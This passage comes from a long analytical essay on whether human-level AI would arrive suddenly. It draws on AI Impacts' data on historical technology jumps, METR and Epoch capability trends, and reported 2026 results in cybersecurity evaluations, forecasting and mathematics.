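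So if human-level AI is an improved language model that costs about as much to run as today's, very many copies of it will exist almost at once. OpenAI could switch its users to the new model without buying any chips. AI Impacts' reply would still apply, because the new copies would replace slightly worse ones. Hardware would multiply the effect of the new model's added abilities, but the size of the improvement over the old model would decide how sudden the arrival was.

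Companies could also find more hardware for a much better AI even if none was idle. Anthropic spent most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If running copies became more valuable than experiments, Anthropic could more than triple the hardware serving customers by reassigning what it already has. It could also outbid others for more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. At 10^15 FLOP per second per copy, Colossus 1 alone could run 300,000 copies. A chip shortage would not stop a buyer with a far more profitable use for chips, because a shortage means only that all the chips are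 in use at current prices.

The shortage may also be easing. Brokers say some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic has returned chips and that SpaceX has cut its rents. Meanwhile, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $895 billion, mostly on computing that suppliers have yet to deliver. If AI software stopped improving for several years while those chips arrived, and customers did not want them all, some machines would sit idle. A breakthrough after that would be much closer to the late, sudden change that Shulman and Sandberg described.

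## How often other technologies have jumped

Heninger looked only for technologies that caught up after an interruption. AI Impacts also ran a much broader search for sudden progress of any kind, to judge how likely a jump is before considering anything special about AI. It collected about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. The researchers then looked for data that could confirm or refute each suggestion, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. They left out measures that would jump for trivial reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. When they described their method, they had not finished investigating about fifty suggestions.

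As with chess, the researchers extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, using the average rate between two earlier points. They changed the expected rate only after two jumps in a row. They called a jump "robust" if it clearly broke from an established trend, which ruled out surprising points in sparse or noisy data.

How large a jump appears can depend heavily on the curve it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It came about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships. But those warships had followed a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

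In the final results, from April 2020, AI Impacts reports on 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump worth more than 10 years of progress, and 15 had one worth more than 100. The researchers found 88 jumps altogether, which came from 63 events. Only ten events caused a jump that was both robust and worth more than 100 years:

| Event | What improved | Size of the jump in years |
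|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
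| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

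### Nuclear weapons

Early gunpowder was about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The best explosive of 1942 was 1.85 times as powerful as TNT, so explosives had improved 3.7-fold in 1,142 years. Then came Fat Man, the bomb that the United States used on Nagasaki, which was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT. If explosives had kept improving at the old exponential rate, reaching that level would have taken

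1,142 × ln(4,500 / 1.85) / ln(1.85 / 0.5) ≈ 6,800 years

A straight line through the same data gives about 3.8 million years, so the exact figure means little. The jump was enormous either way.

The jump may disappear if we measure cost instead of weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. Building one more bomb like Fat Man cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if we divide the whole project's cost among the nine bombs built by 1946. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but nuclear explosives don't seem to have been cheaper at first. Weight was arguably the better measure, since nuclear weapons let a single aircraft destroy a city, but someone choosing a measure in 1940 could easily have picked cost.

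Yudkowsky and Byrnes both use nuclear chain reactions to explain how AI could improve suddenly. AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power to the huge gap between the energy released by chemical and nuclear reactions, and thinks the chain reaction was not directly responsible. Physicists also realised late that such a bomb was possible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the United States tried to build one almost as soon as it saw that it could. If the bomb was already worth a vast project by then, nobody had a reason to build up to it gradually. The undiscovered algorithm Byrnes describes would be similar, because people could already afford to run it.

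### Penicillin

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* finds that penicillin did not produce a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate, in syphilis deaths or cases. American companies began mass-producing the drug between 1942 and 1944, doctors soon preferred it for treating syphilis, and US deaths from the disease eventually fell by 98 percent. But the largest departure from the trend in deaths was equal to five years of progress and came around 1940, before there was enough American penicillin to treat ten people. The largest departure in cases, in 1944, was equal to four years. The researchers had only three years of earlier data on cases, and they admit that the early fall in deaths is strange enough that they may have misunderstood something.

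Part of the explanation is that the previous treatment already worked. A course of arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90 percent of the patients who finished it. But it took about a year and had serious toxic effects, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to cure them. Penicillin took about eight days and cured around 85 percent at first, and nearly everyone could finish the course. Of 100 patients who started treatment, the old drugs would have cured about 23 and penicillin about 85.

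Penicillin might have been a jump in the share of syphilis patients cured, though it clearly was not one in reducing deaths or cases. Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, estimated that it could have been worth at least thirty years of progress if little had improved since the first arsenic drug, but could not find the data to check. Doctors adopted that drug in 1910, and it was itself a huge improvement on mercury, which killed many patients.

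### What the large jumps had in common

Four of the ten events were new ways to get something across the Atlantic. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that this measure is so prone to jumps because a technology can improve gradually for years before it can make the crossing, and those improvements then affect the record all at once. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and ocean liners averaged that speed by 1909, so a plane able to cross the ocean in 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no plane could fly the 1,600 miles or so without stopping until 1919, and by then planes were about four times as fast as the best liners.

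This is probably the best historical support for a sudden arrival, because it resembles the argument that AI lacks one ability and could make full use of its others once it gained that one. But it is not evidence that the arrival would be a surprise. Planes had fought in a world war before one flew the Atlantic non-stop. Grace thinks people could also have forecast the missile jump of 1957 by comparing the speeds of rockets and planes.

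Jumps were also more common in features of a product than in how well it did its job. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, and the Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away but fired small shells inaccurately. Both may have broken records mainly because few people had wanted a ship that large or a gun with that range. Six trends measured something close to a product's main purpose, and these had only two jumps in total, neither worth 100 years of progress. Those six may be the fairest comparison for AI, since people mostly care about how useful it is, but six is a very small sample.

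A jump often marked the start of faster progress. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for a superconductor rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace had only looked at this pattern briefly, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress rather than a return to the old trend.

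### Problems with applying this to AI

AI Impacts chose many of its trends because somebody suspected a jump, so the share of trends with jumps is much too high to apply to technology in general. The group calls its figures a loose upper bound. The researchers also studied some trends for only short periods and dropped suggestions for which they could not find data, which partly offsets this bias.

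The choice of measure can create a jump as well as hide one. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. For a 140-character message, this was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, but a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Progress in AI could similarly look sudden on one test but not on another.

Measuring jumps in years is also awkward in a field that moves as fast as AI. A reader commenting on a later survey imagined a secret project that spent $1 trillion on an AI system when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. That would be a 10,000-fold jump in spending, but at the rate training compute was then growing, it would equal slightly less than four years of progress, so AI Impacts would not count it. A jump in AI could therefore be much too small for the table above and still leave everyone else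 too far behind to catch up.

AI Impacts also leaves out first examples, which always take a count from zero to one. Some people object that human-level AI might be such a case, with important abilities that start at a high level because nothing earlier had them. The first plane, for instance, was already 40 feet wide. AI Impacts replies that an ability that mattered would also cause a jump in something people already measure, such as how well they turn resources into profit. This is a good reply as long as somebody is measuring the right thing, and AI Impacts accepts that its search may have missed very broad measures.

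### A survey of fifty technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably had not been thinking about jumps. He relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article and his own judgement. He decided that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24 percent of the 50 technologies), including those in aviation, printing, radar and aluminium.

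This sample is less biased, but the judgements are much less careful. Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many of them, and he guessed that only a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust jump. That would be 4 of the 50 technologies, which he rounded up to about 10 percent. A small check on this guess comes from a reader, who noted that AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies Sempere thought had plausibly had a big jump, and had confirmed three. If the same share of all 12 held up, about 5 of the 50 would pass, which is also about 10 percent.

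The survey came up again in a conversation about gradualism that followed the 2021 debates between Yudkowsky and Christiano. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had started from about a 5 percent chance of a jump, and Sempere objected that his own figure was much higher. Shah accepted 24 percent for a big jump at some point in a technology's history, but he thought a jump just as AI reached human level was much less likely. He also questioned several of Sempere's cases. Petroleum use did jump, for example, but this does not show that people suddenly became much better at heating their homes or travelling.

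Sempere put the chance of a large, robust jump in AI at about 30 percent, three times his figure for technologies in general. He said he had not reached this number in a principled way. He chose it partly because GPT-3 might have been a jump, but readers replied that it had continued an existing trend.

### A base rate for human-level AI

AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or roughly a 1 percent chance of one in a given trend over a decade. But human-level AI is a particular level of ability, and a large jump passes many levels at once, so the share of a technology's progress that comes from such jumps matters more than how often they happen. Grace puts this share at 14 percent on average across the trends, and 38 percent in trends that had at least one such jump.

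Sempere's survey suggests that only about 10 percent of technologies ever have a large, robust jump. If such jumps make up 38 percent of progress in those technologies, they account for about 4 percent of progress overall. A reasonable starting estimate is therefore about a 4 percent chance that human-level AI arrives in a large jump, with 14 percent as a rough upper limit. These figures combine two quite different samples and leave out smaller jumps that could still matter in AI. But they are higher than AI Impacts implied in its essay on AGI, which called the base rate "extremely low" before the investigation was finished. Grace later wrote that jumps had turned out to be more common than expected.

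Bayes' rule shows how strong an argument about AI would have to be to overturn this estimate:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a jump is coming / chance of the evidence if not)

A 4 percent chance is odds of 1 to 24, so raising it to 50 percent would take evidence that is 24 times as likely if a jump is coming as if one isn't. Raising it to 90 percent would take evidence that is 216 times as likely. Starting from 14 percent, the figures are about 6 and 55.

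Specific evidence can be that strong. Once physicists knew how much energy uranium could release, they could learn very little about the first nuclear bomb from the slow history of gunpowder. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. Both arguments relied on a quantity that people could calculate in advance.

The comparison with apes and the argument from a simple algorithm are not supported by such a number, so they might raise the odds severalfold but probably not 24-fold. AI Impacts says it would find the case for an intelligence explosion strong if models based on measured relationships predicted very fast growth. The equivalent for continual learning would be a good estimate of how many jobs AI could already do if it could learn them the way a new employee does.

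## Whether measured AI capabilities rise smoothly

Forecasters can now use AI's own track record as well as the histories of other technologies, such as ships and explosives. Researchers have tested hundreds of models and can check whether the scores rose steadily or jumped. The scores need careful interpretation, though, because steady improvement can have sudden effects.

LeCun's formula for errors that add up shows how. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^20:

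| Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising an AI's success rate from 80 to 90 percent per step makes little difference to someone who needs a whole 20-step task done, because the AI still fails about seven times out of eight. At 99 percent per step, it usually succeeds. Someone who counted only finished tasks would see a nearly useless system become useful within a few versions, but could have anticipated the change by tracking the success rate per step.

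The same formula also gives the number of steps in a task that the AI completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If an AI must get every step of a task right, and each step has the same independent chance of success, the longest task it can complete about half the time is about 3 steps at 80 percent accuracy per step, 7 at 90 percent, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles this length, so task length grows exponentially if the error rate halves at regular intervals.

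Real work is more complicated, partly because an AI that notices a mistake can fix it. If a system that gets 90 percent of steps right learns to catch and correct half of its errors, its chance of finishing the 20-step task rises from 12 to 36 percent. An AI that learns to check its own work could therefore appear to improve suddenly on all long tasks at once.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They found that on some tasks, models below a certain size did no better than guessing, while larger models did much better. Nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models, and the researchers asked whether further scaling would produce more of them.

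In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might come from how the tests are scored. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a test that accepts only an exact answer can show a sharp jump while the probability the model gives to each correct token rises smoothly and predictably. As in the 20-step calculation, the probabilities multiply. If all five tokens of an answer must be right, raising the chance for each from 50 to 70 to 90 percent raises the score from 3 to 17 to 59 percent.

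*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case. Let Z be a model's underlying score on a question and τ the pass mark. The test reports only

A = probability that Z > τ

Suppose that a model's average underlying score, Z, rises by one point with every tenfold increase in compute, and that its scores on individual questions are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of one point. If the smallest model's average is three points below the pass mark, five models, each with ten times the compute of the last, will pass 0.1, 2, 16, 50 and 84 percent of the questions. Judged by pass rate, the first two models seem almost unable to do the task and the last two seem capable, even though the average score rises by the same amount each time.

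Some jumps in performance remain even with better scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports experiments with models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting numbers and the order of training. For some seeds, performance rose steadily with model size, while for others it jumped. Near the size where the jumps occurred, the models fell into separate groups, some that had learned the skill and some that had not. These groups were still visible under a continuous measure of error.

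The chance that a model would learn the skill changed smoothly. If 10 percent of small models learn it, 50 percent of medium ones and 90 percent of large ones, the average over many training runs rises smoothly. But a company that trains one model of each size might see two failures and then a success. Leading companies cannot afford to train their largest models dozens of times, so they could be surprised even if they chose the right measure. However, the experiments used fairly simple tasks, and it is unclear how often this happens in the largest models.

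Even a real jump in capability may be narrow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes the abrupt improvements as specific to particular tasks, so a model that suddenly learns one kind of arithmetic does not make a similar jump in law.

Schaeffer's argument is a good reason to distrust a jump on a chart, but the effects of a jump are still real. If a company will use AI for its accounts only when the AI makes fewer than one serious mistake a year, that pass mark is a requirement of the job. A smooth underlying score then helps predict when the company will start using AI only if somebody is measuring the score and knows the pass mark.

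### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI, measures tasks by how long they take people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits the curve

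log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log2(t)

where P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and α and β come from the fit. At P = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A horizon of that length does not mean that an AI can work for two hours, or do everything a person can do in that time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

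The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. METR (2026) estimates that it doubled about every 196 days over the whole period. For models since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 165 days with its original tasks and 131 days with a larger set introduced in January 2026. The choice of tasks matters a lot, though these two estimates are just about compatible within their margins of error. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 131 days multiplies it by almost 7.

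Progress had already sped up somewhat by mid-2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, down from 185 in 2024. He had thought much larger training runs might produce a leap, but he saw no very large jumps.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after it and scored about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, called the forecast much too low. The two scores imply a doubling in about 60 days, but the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model exactly on the 131-day doubling trend would have scored about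 seven and a half hours, which is within that interval, so the result may or may not have been a jump above the trend.

The interval was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The test might therefore not have shown a jump from 20 hours to 200.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, autumn 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. Individual horizons were less reliable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in the human completion times could more than double or halve them. The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change it.

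Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether equal steps on METR's scale are equally hard for AI. They re-examined 26 AI systems and 228 tasks with a model in which difficulty can rise unevenly with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI improving at a constant rate would pass through the easier range quickly, and its horizon would seem to jump. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result shows that a sudden rise in the horizon can come from the scale rather than from faster improvement in the AI.

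METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

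The gap may be very large in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gives September's leading models a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison is rough, because 26.7 hours is an estimate based on other tests, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But a long horizon on tidy tasks does not carry over to messy ones, and OpenAI's figure grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

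### One number from many tests

A single test is useful only for a short time. Bad models and terrible models both score close to zero, and good and excellent models both score close to 100 percent. Epoch AI gets around this by combining about 40 tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It gives each model an ability θ and each test a difficulty b and a steepness a, and assumes that a model's score is

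score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Epoch uses an S-shaped curve to relate a model's score on a test to the model's ability (θ), the test's difficulty (b) and the steepness of the curve (a). A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Epoch picks the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce the known scores of around 200 models, which lets it compare models that never took the same test.

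Under this formula, a score can rise suddenly on one test even when progress is steady. If θ rises by one unit a year, the score on a test with a = 1 takes about six years to go from 5 to 95 percent. On a test with a = 6, it takes about one year. Epoch's method attributes the faster rise to the test's steepness, not to a leap in capability, unless scores on other tests speed up at the same time.

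Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for such a leap in the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. It fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checks how well each curve predicts the next six months. For the first three measures, a pair of straight lines worked best, one for ordinary models and one for the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary models.

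The arrival of reasoning models is probably the clearest break in the general record of language models. It came with a change of method, as people who expect human-level AI to arrive suddenly would predict. But reasoning models did not take AI from far below human ability to the human level in one step, and most of their effect has come from the faster progress that followed. Epoch could not determine the exact rate of growth because several accelerating curves fitted each measure well.

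WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. The speed-up may be much smaller in work that is hard to check.

### Whether Claude Mythos Preview broke the trend

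When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published its own test for a break in the pace of progress. It built a version of Epoch's index from about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, then fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three models Anthropic chose as the turning point.

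Anthropic said that Mythos Preview appeared to be above the earlier trend, but that the error bars were large because few of Anthropic's tests were hard enough for the model. The company said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue, and it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Claude Opus 4.7, which came soon afterwards from a smaller model family, was within the margin of error of the earlier trend.

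Telling whether progress has jumped once or become faster takes scores from later models as well as the first new one. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year. Eight months after a change, it would be 10 points above its old trend whether it had jumped by 10 points once or had been rising twice as fast. After 16 months, it would still be 10 points above the trend with the single jump, but 20 points above with the faster rise.

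Some of those later models were inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

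Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), a commenter on *LessWrong*, replotted the points and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. This combination seems the most natural reading, since a new and larger family of models could easily bring both.

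Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public evidence shows a clear change of pace and possibly a modest jump.

### Freelance work

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 41.3 percent in November 2026, which seems to be a jump. But a project usually has many parts, and a client may reject it if any of them is bad. If every project had 20 parts, the two scores would correspond to success rates of 83 and 96 percent on each part. The share of bad parts would have fallen by about three quarters, which is fast progress but much less dramatic than a 16-fold rise in finished projects.

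The October score alone was almost no use for prediction, because it was near the bottom of the scale and there was no earlier score to compare it with. By September 2026 there was a trend, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scoring about 21 percent in Anthropic's comparison. An S-shaped curve is easier to extend using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rose from 0.026 to 0.27 in 11 months, doubling about every 3.3 months. Another two months at that rate would have brought the success rate to 29 percent.

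Fable 5.2 therefore beat the trend by about 12 percentage points, or two to three months of progress. It ran at a high effort setting, which may explain some of the difference. A freelancer might well experience the change as sudden, but anyone who had followed the index would have expected much of it.

### Breaking into computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI can take over simulated computer networks. One network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to take over. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in at least one of ten attempts. A model with a 90 percent chance of success at each step would complete all 32 about 3 percent of the time, and one with a 99 percent chance would do so 72 percent of the time. Mythos Preview also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model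 had failed all ten.

The institute also counts how many steps a model completes on average, which shows progress long before a model finishes them all. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines such step counts with other results from about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. An early version of Mythos Preview had been close to GPT-5.5, so much of the lead apparently came late in the model's development.

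Seven months is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity, but it could be a long time for companies that have to fix their software before attackers find the faults. The index mostly measures how well a model exploits faults that somebody has described to it. Finding new faults is a separate skill, and the evidence for a jump in that skill is weaker.

That evidence is weaker than it first looks. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to find such vulnerabilities, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor vulnerability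 and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that the model's main advantage in this work may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which faults are serious. That could still make a large practical difference, because people have to check what the AI finds.

A more abrupt change came later in the year. On 1 December the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest test network in every run they completed, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a few versions earlier, had never succeeded. The models faced no active defenders, their safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start, so real networks may be harder to take over.

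Nobody could have predicted this from Sol's success rate, because a model that never finishes might be failing at the first step or the last. The Mythos results did make it likely that some model would soon beat harder networks, since AI was ahead of a trend that was already rising fast, but the institute could not tell from them which version would do it.

### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI with professional forecasters. In the spring of 2025, a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by only 0.26 points, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* treats as a statistical tie.

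In this case AI approached the human level and then stayed close to it. A straight line drawn from spring 2025 to spring 2026 would have put the bots several points ahead by the summer. One explanation is that both teams are getting close to the limit of what anyone can know about these questions in advance. If so, even a far more capable AI would score only slightly better than people.

The same progress looks more like an event in a different contest, the Metaculus Cup, where AI systems took the top two places in September 2026. No AI had won the cup before. A small lead is enough to win a contest, just as a small improvement can be enough to pass a test. Because the gap was closing, an AI was likely to win eventually, but luck would have influenced which cup it won.

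### Mathematics

In about eight weeks in autumn 2026, AI settled more famous problems than most mathematicians had expected to see settled in their lifetimes. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. Both concern how hard certain problems are for computers. AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November, and on 24 November OpenAI released a proof of exactly how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two large tables of numbers grows with their size.

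Weaker successes had come first. After the Olympiad gold-medal result in 2025, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, and by July another model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Epoch's mathematics index had also been rising faster since reasoning models appeared. These results gave people reason to expect that AI would soon solve harder problems.

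But no test score showed how much harder, because GPT-6 Astra had almost reached the top of FrontierMath in September. A test with so little room left cannot distinguish a model that solves very difficult exercises from one that can prove a conjecture experts have worked on for decades. Earlier in the year, Patel, who follows the field closely, had predicted that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he predicted it would arrive much sooner, largely because of the progress in mathematics.

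Steady progress could produce such a burst. If the difficulties of 1,000 well-known open problems followed a bell curve and AI's ability rose by one standard deviation at a time, AI might solve 1 problem at first, then 23 in total, then 159 and then 500. The steps are equal, but the number of solutions rises sharply once AI reaches the range where most problems lie. The real distribution is unknown, so this example shows only that a burst does not require a jump in ability.

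AI companies also put more effort into famous mathematical problems. In September, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners criticised the companies for treating these problems as a benchmark. If the companies used more computing power on the problems, some solutions may have come from the extra spending, like some of the software vulnerabilities found in the spring.

A single lucky insight does not easily explain the burst. Anthropic's model found the core of its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its version, and the solved problems come from different fields. A general rise in ability at two companies fits these facts better than one secret discovery, and it supports LeCun's view that nobody keeps an advance to themselves for long. AI still could not solve every problem. In late November, P versus NP, the best-known problem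 in computer science, remained open, and OpenAI had published only partial results on two other problems of similar fame.

Mathematics provides a strong case that individual results can be sudden. A conjecture is either proved or not, and for many conjectures nobody had a score for partial progress. In September, a mathematician could have learned very little from a general index of AI capabilities about whether a particular conjecture would be settled by the end of the year.

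### What an average can hide

An index that averages scores for 100 abilities can rise smoothly even if every ability arrives suddenly. If a different ability goes from 0 to 100 overnight each month while the others stay where they are, the index rises by exactly one point a month for more than eight years. It would rise in the same way if all 100 abilities improved together by one point a month.

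A smooth index can therefore show that most of the tested abilities did not jump at the same time, but not that a particular ability will arrive gradually. A single decisive insight into intelligence should make most abilities jump together, and the closest thing to that so far has been the arrival of reasoning models. The lack of a larger jump so far counts against the strongest version of the sudden-arrival view for language models, but not against Byrnes's view, because he expects the jump to come from something other than language models.

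An index also takes time to reveal a change. In Epoch's simulations, a doubling in the rate of progress became reliably detectable after two to three months. Detection that slow would be useful in a takeoff lasting years, but nearly useless if a single training run could complete the takeoff in a week, as Byrnes thinks possible. Companies also keep some models private for a while, which delays the public record further.

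The most important limit is probably what the tests leave out. An average cannot show that a model lacks an ability if no test measures it, and an index made mostly of tasks that a computer can grade provides little evidence about judgement or learning on the job. Hong found that the two models at the top of the ECI in November still failed to meet Epoch's standard for its own employees' work. If an unmeasured ability suddenly improved, the index might hardly move, even if the number of jobs AI could do rose sharply.

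Capability measures can also stay on trend when a more basic measure does not. OpenAI's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, have recently broken from their trend, while the ECI and another capability index have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a model could become much better at prediction without doing much better on tests that reward long reasoning. If developers later closed that gap, its test scores might rise quickly, even though the improvement in prediction that made this possible had happened earlier.

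## How chips, memory and power shape the trade-offs AI systems make

AI can be much better than people at mathematics but worse at learning a job, partly because it runs on different hardware. A brain has a lot of memory and uses little power, but its parts are slow. A chip does arithmetic extremely fast but can hold and move comparatively little data. A design that suits one would often waste the other's strengths, so there is little reason to expect AI to acquire abilities in the same order as people, or to need the same relative resources for each.

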